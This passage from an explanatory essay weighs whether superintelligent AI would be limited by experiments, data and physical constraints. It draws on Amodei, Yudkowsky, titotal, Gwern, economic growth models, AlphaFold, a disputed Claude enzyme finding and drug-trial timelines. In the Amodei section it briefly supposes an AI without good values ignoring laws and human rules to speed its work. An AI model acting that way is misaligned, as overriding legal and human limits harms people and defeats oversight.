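Even in that case, people could respond to abundant thought by buying more of what had become scarce. With σ at 0.5, doubling the experiments at the start raises output by only a third. After thought has grown a hundredfold, the same doubling nearly doubles output, from 1.98 to 3.92. Abundant thought would therefore make laboratories far more valuable, and investors would have a strong reason to build more of them. Premise 3 is most convincing for the period before they do.

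Inputs are usually harder to substitute for one another in the short run. Thinking harder this afternoon won't bring Hosu's niobium any sooner. But another of Hosu's readers doubted that a superhuman intelligence would wait a month for niobium, because the more options it could search through, the more likely it would be to find a faster way to get some. With a year's notice, it might also design an experiment that needed a different metal. We don't know the elasticity for this kind of thinking, apart from some disputed estimates for AI research. Figures from today's laboratories may understate it over ten years.

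### Amodei's five limits

Amodei lists five things that could limit what intelligence achieves.

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and it also takes time to make hardware, talk to people or use existing software. Experiments often have to happen in sequence because each builds on the last.
- **The need for data.** Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's with the same accelerator data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
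- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only three weeks.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computers must spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit of information they erase.

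He regards only the laws of physics as absolute limits. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time, even if they never disappear completely. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. Physicists might get their new accelerator, and governments might adopt faster rules for clinical trials.

How much human constraints slow an AI depends partly on its values. Amodei says that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to do its work, and that an AI without them would bring the discussion back to risk. Rules that slow work on a cure may therefore do less to slow an AI that ignores them.

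Some readers think Amodei expects too little. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, one critic takes him to believe that machines much smarter than the ones he describes would not accomplish much more. The critic doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, since machines could put far more thought into each one than our whole civilisation has put into any topic so far. Another participant suggested that humanlike robots could make experiments at least ten times faster by taking over the manual work.

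A list of obstacles doesn't prove that nobody will find a way around them, but removing one speeds up a project only until another becomes the limit. If a project spends a third of its time on each of three delays, eliminating two makes it three times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast would require removing 99% of the total delay, including any time spent waiting for cells to divide, which robots can't shorten by working through the night.

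### Tools that build tools

Most ways around these limits involve new instruments, which somebody has to build. Hosu argues in his first essay that humanity has advanced by using tools to make better tools rather than by breeding cleverer people. In his example, better bronze tools eventually led to the furnaces and ore trade that smiths needed to make steel, which gave them better tools. He says that someone who wants a better battery or microscope today must wait thousands of hours while factories build the tools for better factories.

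The history of steel supports his argument less than he thinks. Iron ore turns into metal well below iron's melting point, at temperatures copper smelters could already reach, and the ore is much more common than the tin used in bronze. A modern metallurgist sent back to 2000 BC could probably have made a little steel with the furnaces of the time. To make small amounts, smiths mainly needed to know the method. They had to learn it by trial and error, so a cleverer smith might have found it sooner but would still have ruined a lot of ore.

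Kelly also gives tools most of the credit for progress. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, he writes that the microscope opened a new world from which germ theory "quickly" came. But Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, and most doctors did not accept that germs cause disease until the late nineteenth century. Inadequate tools caused part of the delay, since much better lenses arrived only in the 1820s and 1830s, and good stains for bacteria came later. Even so, for much of those two centuries people could see microbes but didn't ask whether they caused disease, or didn't test the idea well. Better thinkers might have saved decades without a better microscope.

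Hosu's argument works best for modern industry. A chip factory takes years to build, and it needs machines that other companies take months or years to make. In the 2008 post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson described how different types of tools can improve one another in a loop. For example, engineers use computers to design chips, and the chips go into the next computers. Amdahl's law applies to each trip round such a loop. If design takes half the time and construction the other half, instant design makes the trip only twice as fast.

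Construction time can be shortened, though. The first of the Liberty ships, America's standard cargo ships in the Second World War, took 244 days to build, and within about two years the average had fallen to around 42. The shipyards had learned to weld large sections separately and then join them, although the steel was no quicker to cut. They had also hired many more workers and practised on hundreds of ships, so better ideas explain only part of the gain. A machine might supply the ideas at once but would probably still need some of the practice.

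### The slowest task

Real projects involve many kinds of work besides thinking and experiments. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) uses a version of the elasticity formula that covers any number of tasks. It mostly assumes an elasticity below 1, which makes the tasks complements. The paper calls this a "weak link" model because the tasks people do worst limit the total.

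The same thing happens in whole economies, where it is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. As farms and factories became more productive, their goods became cheaper and took a smaller share of spending. Services whose productivity had hardly risen took a larger share, and so had more influence on overall growth. The three economists argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth in the long run.

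They apply this to research, which includes tasks such as ordering supplies, analysing data and sequencing genomes. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* draws on their work to argue that automating most of these tasks would have very different effects from automating all of them. That is true, but automating most of them can still speed up research a lot. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines do 90% of the tasks instantly, at no cost. If the remaining tasks go no faster than before, research goes ten times as fast. If all the researchers move to the remaining tasks, and ten times as many people get ten times as much done, it goes a hundred times as fast. The tenfold figure is the better guide when the remaining tasks consist of waiting for cells to grow, and the hundredfold figure when they consist of work that more people can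 share.

Even complete automation might not lead to unlimited growth. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing for ideas in a pond that may run out of good ones. An AI could fish better, but it would not change what is in the pond. It might still have an advantage over human scientists, who must spend more and more years learning earlier findings, because it could take in far more of them.

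Their cautionary example is the computer. Computers now do arithmetic about a hundred billion times faster than they did during the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have improved only modestly over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of the heat from burning fuel any engine can turn into useful work. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one narrow skill need not transform an economy, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do nearly all kinds of thinking, because people still had to do everything except the arithmetic.

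The example of power stations also depends on what we count as the essential task. No heat engine can beat Carnot's limit, but people need electricity, and solar panels supply it without burning anything. Their price fell by about 90% in the 2010s. A task that looks impossible to improve may become unnecessary if somebody finds another way to meet the need.

Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence, dividing all work into cognitive and physical tasks. They think it uncontroversial that production needs physical tasks, so limitless intelligence might have only modest direct effects on the output of goods. In their model, it matters more whether the superintelligence can find better ways to do physical tasks. If progress on physical tasks rises with intelligence, both accelerate together, but if physical tasks have a fixed maximum productivity, output levels off however intelligent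 the machine becomes. They don't estimate which possibility is nearer the truth. The materials project has the same uncertainty on a small scale, because its speedup depends on how many eight-week experiments a better thinker could avoid.

A superintelligence could achieve a lot even if the whole economy grew slowly. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease could hold total growth down while AI transformed broad sectors and greatly raised living standards. Farming now accounts for only a small share of output in rich countries, largely because it became so productive that food is cheap. If an AI made most cancers as cheap to treat as an ear infection, it would solve a real problem for patients, but spending on cancer would fall and national income might barely change.

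## How much can be learned from data that already exists?

A better thinker might need fewer experiments if it could learn more from existing results. Kelly thought that no amount of reading would explain the human body, and he is almost certainly right about the body as a whole. But researchers usually ask smaller questions, such as why one alloy cracks or what one protein does, and the answer to one of these might be in the literature without anyone having noticed.

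### When more thought can't help

Suppose that two theories, A and B, both try to explain the same data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before anyone saw the data. The middle fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how well the two theories predicted the data. If they predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A superintelligence would also get a ratio of 1. It might still prefer A because A is simpler, but that preference wouldn't come from the data.

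Theories seldom agree exactly, though. If their predictions differ by d, and each measurement has a random error of typical size e, then the number of measurements needed to favour the true theory by a factor of K is about

n ≈ 2 × (e/d)² × ln K

When measurement errors are ten times as large as the difference between two hypotheses' predictions, about 900 measurements give odds of 100 to 1 for one hypothesis over the other. When the errors are a thousand times as large, it takes about nine million. A big enough archive can therefore settle a question that nobody had in mind when collecting it, and a machine that searched the archive thoroughly might settle many. But these figures assume that the errors are random. If every thermometer in the archive reads half a degree too high, the average of a million readings will be very precise but still half a degree too high.

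### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim that people waste most of their data comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. The stars begin to change brightness, one each second, and after a month and a half they have transmitted about 4.2 million bits. People work out that the bits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and by the fifth the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

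Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. It might rank the theory below Newton's, but general relativity would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame also showed a bent blade of grass.

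He accepts some limits on what can be learned from data. One more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks people never come close to these limits. Twenty bits, used perfectly, would pick out one theory from a million, and a single uncompressed webcam picture contains several million bits.

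The story is weak evidence, since its author decides which of the physicists' guesses are right. Even in the story, the third picture forces the physicists to make major revisions to the theory they built on the first two. A summary of the story reposted on LessWrong as *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, that a huge team could get something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. But that seems to require a third frame, since two give only one average speed and can't show that the speed is changing.

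### Two apples and a breeze

A computational physicist who writes as titotal tested a stronger version of the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Yudkowsky had written only that the machine would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity. titotal took him to mean that it would think Newton's theory very likely after three frames, and Einstein's fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal defends this reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equation, and that an equation is useful only once evidence has singled it out.

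The machine could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its middle move further than those near its edges, some marks disappear round one side, and others appear on the opposite side. This suggests that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that it is accelerating. After that, new frames quickly become less useful, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

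Under Newton's theory, the apples in the picture attract each other, but two apples filmed falling side by side don't visibly move closer. If each weighs 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes an apple about seven billion times as hard. With no other forces, the gap would shrink by about three millionths of a millimetre in ten seconds, and the apples would take about 30 hours to meet. (titotal gives five days because the calculation doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but the argument doesn't depend on this figure.)

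If the machine could measure the gap in each ten-second video to within a millimetre, the formula for n gives more than a trillion videos, or about 400,000 years of footage, to reach odds of 100 to 1. Even that might not be enough, because the errors wouldn't be random. Two apples close together change the flow of air between them, which might draw them together slightly. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but as titotal says, nobody does that kind of experiment by accident. Cavendish used lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

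The webcam shows that things fall, but this has many possible explanations. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation needs an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away than the apple. A machine that preferred simple theories would have little reason to start with that explanation. If it did, it would still have to work out how gravity weakens with distance, which a film of one apple can't show.

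General relativity is much further out of reach. Three frames of ordinary video cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls two centimetres. Newton's and Einstein's theories give distances for that fall that differ by less than one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and because light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

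titotal then admits to a trick. Both of the pictures in the essay came from animation software whose code contains neither theory of gravity. A machine that deduced general relativity from them would have deduced something that had no part in making them.

The light coming off the apple might be a better place to start than the apple's fall. Special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, grew out of the theory of light, and an apple with drops of water on it reflects and bends light in complicated ways. But an ordinary camera reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, which discards most of the detail physicists learned from.

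The calculation refutes the apple example, at least as titotal reads it, but not Yudkowsky's more general point. titotal agrees that a machine given the same experimental results as humanity could have found the laws of physics far faster, and that no real AI would know so little. How much a picture tells a viewer also depends on what the viewer already knows. *Think Twice* mentions a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, which takes only about 168 bits to specify. But they only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered. People who had never seen a picture of Napoleon would have learned almost nothing about him from it.

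### Einstein had a library

Einstein found general relativity mostly by thinking about old results, and he needed no new experiment. By 1905 he had concluded that no signal travels faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, so one of the two had to be wrong. In 1907 he realised that someone falling freely would not feel their own weight, and he began to treat gravity and acceleration as locally the same. This depended on the observation that all bodies fall equally fast, which the physicist Loránd Eötvös had tested to about one part in 20 million. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had begun in 1854. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859.

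Those eight years consisted almost entirely of thinking, so a much faster thinker could presumably have finished in weeks. A better thinker might also have avoided some mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a version of the theory with the wrong equations, and Einstein defended it for two years. The mathematician David Hilbert, who heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915, reached nearly the same final equations within months.

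But Einstein's starting points came from extensive work by other people. The theory of light summed up decades of laboratory experiments on electricity and magnetism, and the Mercury anomaly came from a century and a half of observations of the planet crossing the Sun. Einstein also used the anomaly to tell good equations from bad ones. He and his friend Michele Besso had calculated that the 1913 version of his theory would account for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, while the final version gave all 43. Kelly can fairly say that nobody could have reached general relativity without those measurements. His opponents can answer that the measurements had been available for half a century before anyone explained them.

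We don't know how many other discoveries like this remain to be made. *Think Twice* gives some older examples. The best is probably the hot-air balloon. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had fire and cloth and had seen smoke rise, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. This may be partly because light, nearly airtight cloth was expensive in the ancient world. Another example is the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the planets. Nobody made anything comparable for about 1,400 years, but that seems to be more because the knowledge was lost than because nobody had thought of it.

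### Calculating instead of measuring

A machine might be able to calculate facts that nobody has measured. Since the 1920s, physicists have known the equation that governs nearly all of chemistry, so in principle a computer could predict how a new material will behave before anyone makes it. In a follow-up to the apple essay, on the practical limits of deduction, titotal explains why knowing the equation is not enough.

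Its main example is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. The gap determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. An exact calculation needs the material's wavefunction, which has a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. On a coarse grid with ten points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million possible arrangements, and N electrons have 10^(3N). The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and so 10⁸⁴ possible arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because electrons are identical, a well-designed program could store far fewer values, but it would still need more than 10⁵⁰. Without this shortcut, a computer with a million times the memory could handle only two more electrons.

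Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular method, density functional theory, replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But physicists then have to guess at the term in the equations that describes how the electrons affect one another. The simplest guess, called LDA, treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform gas of electrons, and it often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A more careful method called GW does much better, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, while LDA's grows with the third. The table compares their running times, assuming that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and that the two methods differ only in how their running times grow.

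| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested a full version of GW in 2006 and found that even it was off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. In 2023, no practical method was guaranteed to have an error below 1% for every material.

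A superintelligence might find a better method. titotal replies that there must be some limit to the accuracy achievable in a given time, and that because nobody knows where it is, it's premature to be confident that a machine could reach 1% or 0.1% accuracy. This is fair, but it's equally premature to be confident that a machine couldn't. Physicists have kept finding better approximations, and quantum computers may eventually help with some of these problems.

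Missing information is harder to overcome than missing computing power. The exact solution for pure silicon won't give the band gap of a particular lump of silicon with unknown impurities. titotal also imagines an AI trying to guess a password from a week of conversation with the person who chose it. It could probably work out the person's age and native language. But if the password is the name of a childhood cat, and a stranger named the cat, the conversation may contain no information about the name. Yudkowsky's own third limit describes this case.

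### Good enough answers

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to a similar argument from the writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that computational chemistry is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Gwern replies that the theorems about hard problems mostly concern finding exact answers, in the worst cases, with methods that work on every case, and that people with real problems rarely need any of these.

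Gwern's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows so quickly with the number of cities that checking them all soon becomes impractical. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Gwern also suggests changing the problem. A warehouse robot with poor eyesight can find its way if its owner puts barcodes on the floor. An engineer who can't predict how one material will behave can sometimes choose another that is easier to predict.

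Gwern is right that exactness is usually unnecessary, but the salesman has an advantage over the chemist. Anyone can add up the length of a route, and mathematicians can prove that no route is shorter than a certain length, so they know how far their answer could be from the best one. A chemist with an approximate answer often can't tell how far off it is without a better calculation or an experiment. An error that looks small can still matter, because 0.05% of a water molecule's total energy is about a fifth of the energy needed to break one of its bonds. Errors like this partly cancel when chemists compare similar molecules, which is one reason their approximations are useful.

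Researchers who use simulation to decide what to test may start with thousands of possible materials, discard 90% with a crude calculation, apply a slower one to the rest, and make only the few that pass both. A recent result in protein design suggests how much laboratory work better predictions can save. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, 22–35% of the proteins designed by two of Anthropic's Claude models bound to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. Both figures come from Anthropic. If they are right, a laboratory would have to make three to five candidates for each success instead of seven to ten. Outside companies still had to make and test the proteins.

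### Fish oil and cold fingers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that published papers can together imply a medical hypothesis that no one has stated. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. Another group reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers turn white and painful in the cold, tend to have viscous blood, sticky platelets and vessels that tighten too easily. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson read both and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

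A small controlled trial tested the idea in 1989. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but it didn't clearly help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

Swanson had read two sets of papers that specialists read separately. He wasn't a doctor, and he did no experiments. Nobody can read more than a tiny part of the medical literature, but a machine could read all of it, which would be an advantage even without superhuman reasoning. This counts against Kelly's suggestion that thinking about the literature achieves nothing.

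On the other hand, links of this kind are easy to find. Many substances affect the blood and many diseases involve it, so a machine that joined them up would produce thousands of hypotheses, most of them wrong. A better thinker could rank them more sensibly. But no paper published by 1986 reported a controlled trial of fish oil in people with Raynaud's, so somebody had to run one to find out whether it helped.

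### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. In the scenario that Kelly mocked, a new AI took a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most of the natural proteins in a blind test with close to laboratory accuracy. By 2022, DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins and rated about a third of them as highly accurate.

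AlphaFold learned to predict these shapes from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment and collected in a public archive since 1971, rather than calculating them from the laws of physics. It also used the sequences of related proteins from many species. If two places in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. Naam had given protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. AlphaFold avoided the difficulty much as Gwern would recommend, by making good approximate predictions for the kinds of protein that living things use.

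Kelly's supporters can point to the half-century of laboratory work that went into the archive. AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for those with no fixed shape. A drug company that knows a protein's shape still doesn't know whether blocking the protein will make patients better.

His opponents can reasonably answer that the archive contained far more than people could get out of it. For each structure in the archive, AlphaFold predicted more than a thousand others. It may not have needed most of the data. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, who built an open version called OpenFold, found that training it on about 10,000 protein chains gave nearly the same accuracy. The archive reached about that size around 1999, although computers were then far too slow and biologists had sequenced many fewer proteins. Scientists needed decades of experiments to make AlphaFold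 possible, but perhaps fewer decades than they took.

### A disputed enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search of existing data that Claude carried out with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The company's biologists asked Claude to look through a large DNA database for interesting new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. One copy found short, repeating pieces of DNA next to one of the genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, which biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the enzyme system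 ART.

The company says an expert would have needed weeks or months for this work. But 950 copies working for 21 hours add up to about 20,000 hours, while an expert working full time for three months puts in about 500. An hour of Claude's time isn't directly comparable with an hour of a biologist's, but the advantage here seems to have come more from the number of copies than from their intelligence.

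Anthropic's claim is also narrower than the headline suggests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an extra protein of unknown function.

Whether Anthropic's AI made this discovery on its own is disputed. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched unpublished work his group had been sharing with Claude. According to the Russian news site The Insider, in *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022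 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He says his group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found for itself. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

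Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests it is more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic implied. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at finding rare items in large datasets and at quickly following many unproductive leads, but not at imaginative breakthroughs.

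If Mestre is right about the dates, people found the enzymes without a superintelligence, and Claude mainly made the search faster. If his drafts reached the model, its discovery may not have been independent. Anthropic can still claim credit for the search if its account is accurate, since unpublished work in Copenhagen would not have helped a model without access to it. Either way, anyone who looked in the right place could have found the repeats in existing DNA data, which counts somewhat against Kelly's argument.

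The data did not show ART's natural function, which is still unknown. Biologists needed twenty years to find out what CRISPR's repeats were for. Anthropic's early experiments suggest that researchers might be able to program ART as they do CRISPR, but other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, told Scripps News that most of the work in science is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

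## Medicine and biology, where experiments take time

Premise 3 looks strongest in medicine, because nobody can be sure that a treatment works until people have taken it and enough time has passed to see what happens to them. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an example. Chinese authorities published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health had settled the vaccine's design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out.

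### Two days of design

The table divides up those 342 days. The dates up to the first injection come from Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* and *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020).

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 11–13 January | 2 | 1% |
| Making and checking the first batch | 13 January–24 February | 42 | 12% |
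| Preparing the first trial | 24 February–16 March | 21 | 6% |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March–27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial | 27 July–30 November | 126 | 37% |
| Final review | 30 November–18 December | 18 | 5% |

By Amdahl's law, instant design would have saved less than 1% of the time. But the design took only two days because scientists had already done most of the thinking, along with years of experiments. They had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew how to hold the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, in the right shape. *Moderna Timeline*, from Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, lists earlier mRNA vaccines against influenza, Zika and other viruses, several of which had reached human trials.

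Moderna finished making the first batch in 25 days and spent another 17 testing and shipping it. Better methods might have shortened this, but a standard sterility test alone takes 14 days, because the laboratory has to wait to see whether any microbes grow.

The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of whom got a placebo. They received two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections from two weeks after the second dose, so each volunteer spent six weeks in the trial before an infection could count. After that, the trial's length depended on how quickly people caught the virus. By the end, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill. Doubling the number of volunteers would have produced that total sooner, but it would not have shortened the six weeks.

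Amodei says that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, about the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation, and that they arguably should have taken about two. Approval in two months would have left two or three weeks to count infections, and the FDA would have had to give up most of the two months of safety monitoring it wanted after the second dose. Researchers could also have deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, and some people offered to take part. These options would have saved time mainly by accepting more risk, and people thought of them without a superintelligence.

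Prediction offers another way to save time. In June 2022 the FDA asked manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters for new variants, and it authorised the new versions two months later without a large trial. It relied on antibody measurements from a similar booster, animal tests and the original vaccine's safety record. By then, researchers knew roughly how antibody levels relate to protection, but they had learned this largely from the big trials of 2020.

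### Ten years of trials

Most drugs take far longer than that vaccine did. In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (an American trade group) and two data companies published averages for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. The table shows these averages, with the usual number of participants added.

| Stage | Purpose | Usual size | Average time | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
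| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose | 20–100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment | 300–3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Let the regulator check the evidence | None | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the four chances gives 7.9%, so about 13 drugs enter trials for each one that reaches the market. The whole process takes ten and a half years on average, not counting the laboratory work beforehand.

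If a company chose better drugs and doubled its success rate in Phase 2, the same number of candidates would produce about twice as many new medicines, but each would still take ten years of trials. Getting a particular drug to patients sooner would require shorter trials. This is probably possible, because few Phase 2 patients take a drug for anything close to the 3.6 years that the phase lasts. Much of the time goes on recruiting patients, raising money, negotiating with hospitals and deciding what to do next, and a capable machine could help with most of these tasks.

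### Better predictions or more candidates

Companies already try hard to choose good drugs, and they have far better tools than they used to. Chemists can make hundreds of times as many compounds a year as they could around 1980, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet between 1950 and 2010 the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved about every nine years, a hundredfold fall in total.

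Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation based on predictive validity, which is how well results in a test model, such as cells or mice, predict results in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test doesn't help predict results in patients and 1 means it ranks every drug correctly. In their calculation, each candidate drug has one score in the test and another in patients, both following a bell curve, and the company takes forward only the candidates with the best test scores.

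The table applies their method to a search in which one candidate in a hundred would work in patients. It shows what percentage of the chosen candidates would work.

| Correlation | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

A company that starts with a correlation of 0.4 and picks one candidate in a thousand can raise its success rate from 14% to 21% by screening ten times as many candidates. Raising the correlation to 0.5 without screening more candidates works slightly better. Raising it to 0.6 helps more than screening a hundred times as many. If the correlation is only 0.1, screening a hundred times as many raises the success rate from about 2% to 3%.

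Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would regard a change of 0.1 in a model's predictive validity as small, if they could detect it at all. They suspect that the industry has gradually used up its best test models. A model that predicts well soon leads to a good treatment, and researchers then move on to diseases with worse models. Hardly anybody has measured predictive validity well enough to check this hypothesis.

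*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, a review of drug research, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised human trials. The share is low partly because nobody had tested 34 of the 76 animal results in the original count, from 2006. Trials had confirmed 28 and contradicted 14. But these were among the most celebrated results in the field, and the same review says that animal research on strokes has shown no sign of carrying over to patients.

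Scannell and Bosley's result counts against premise 3 in one respect, because choosing a good test model is largely a matter of judgement. They suspect that experienced scientists often know which models are poor but use them because they are cheap or fashionable. If better judgement raised the correlation by 0.1, it would help as much as a tenfold increase in laboratory work. Existing data can help too. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence already linked their target to the disease. Scientists had collected much of that genetic data without any particular drug in mind.

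But checking a model's predictions requires results from patients. If n drugs have been tested both in the model and in people, the typical error in the measured correlation ρ between the two sets of results is about (1 − ρ²)/√n. If ρ is 0.5, it takes about 225 drugs to be reasonably sure that the true correlation is between 0.4 and 0.6. Few diseases have had nearly that many, and Scannell and Bosley put the total number of approved drug molecules at only about a thousand. A superintelligence might invent a much better model of Alzheimer's disease and still have trouble showing that it was better. It could act on its best guess and let each trial test the model as well as the drug, but those trials would take years.

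### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five or ten relies mainly on making major discoveries sooner. He thinks biologists underrate AI because they picture a program that analyses data. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that would also invent instruments and run experiments, by controlling robots or by telling people what to do, as the head of a laboratory does.

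His list of discoveries includes the mRNA vaccine, which he says came late partly because other scientists gave the idea too little support. This is a better example of avoidable delay than CRISPR. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the work, struggled for years to get grants for it, and her university demoted her in 1995. Better judgement by funders might have saved several years, even if no experiment had run faster.

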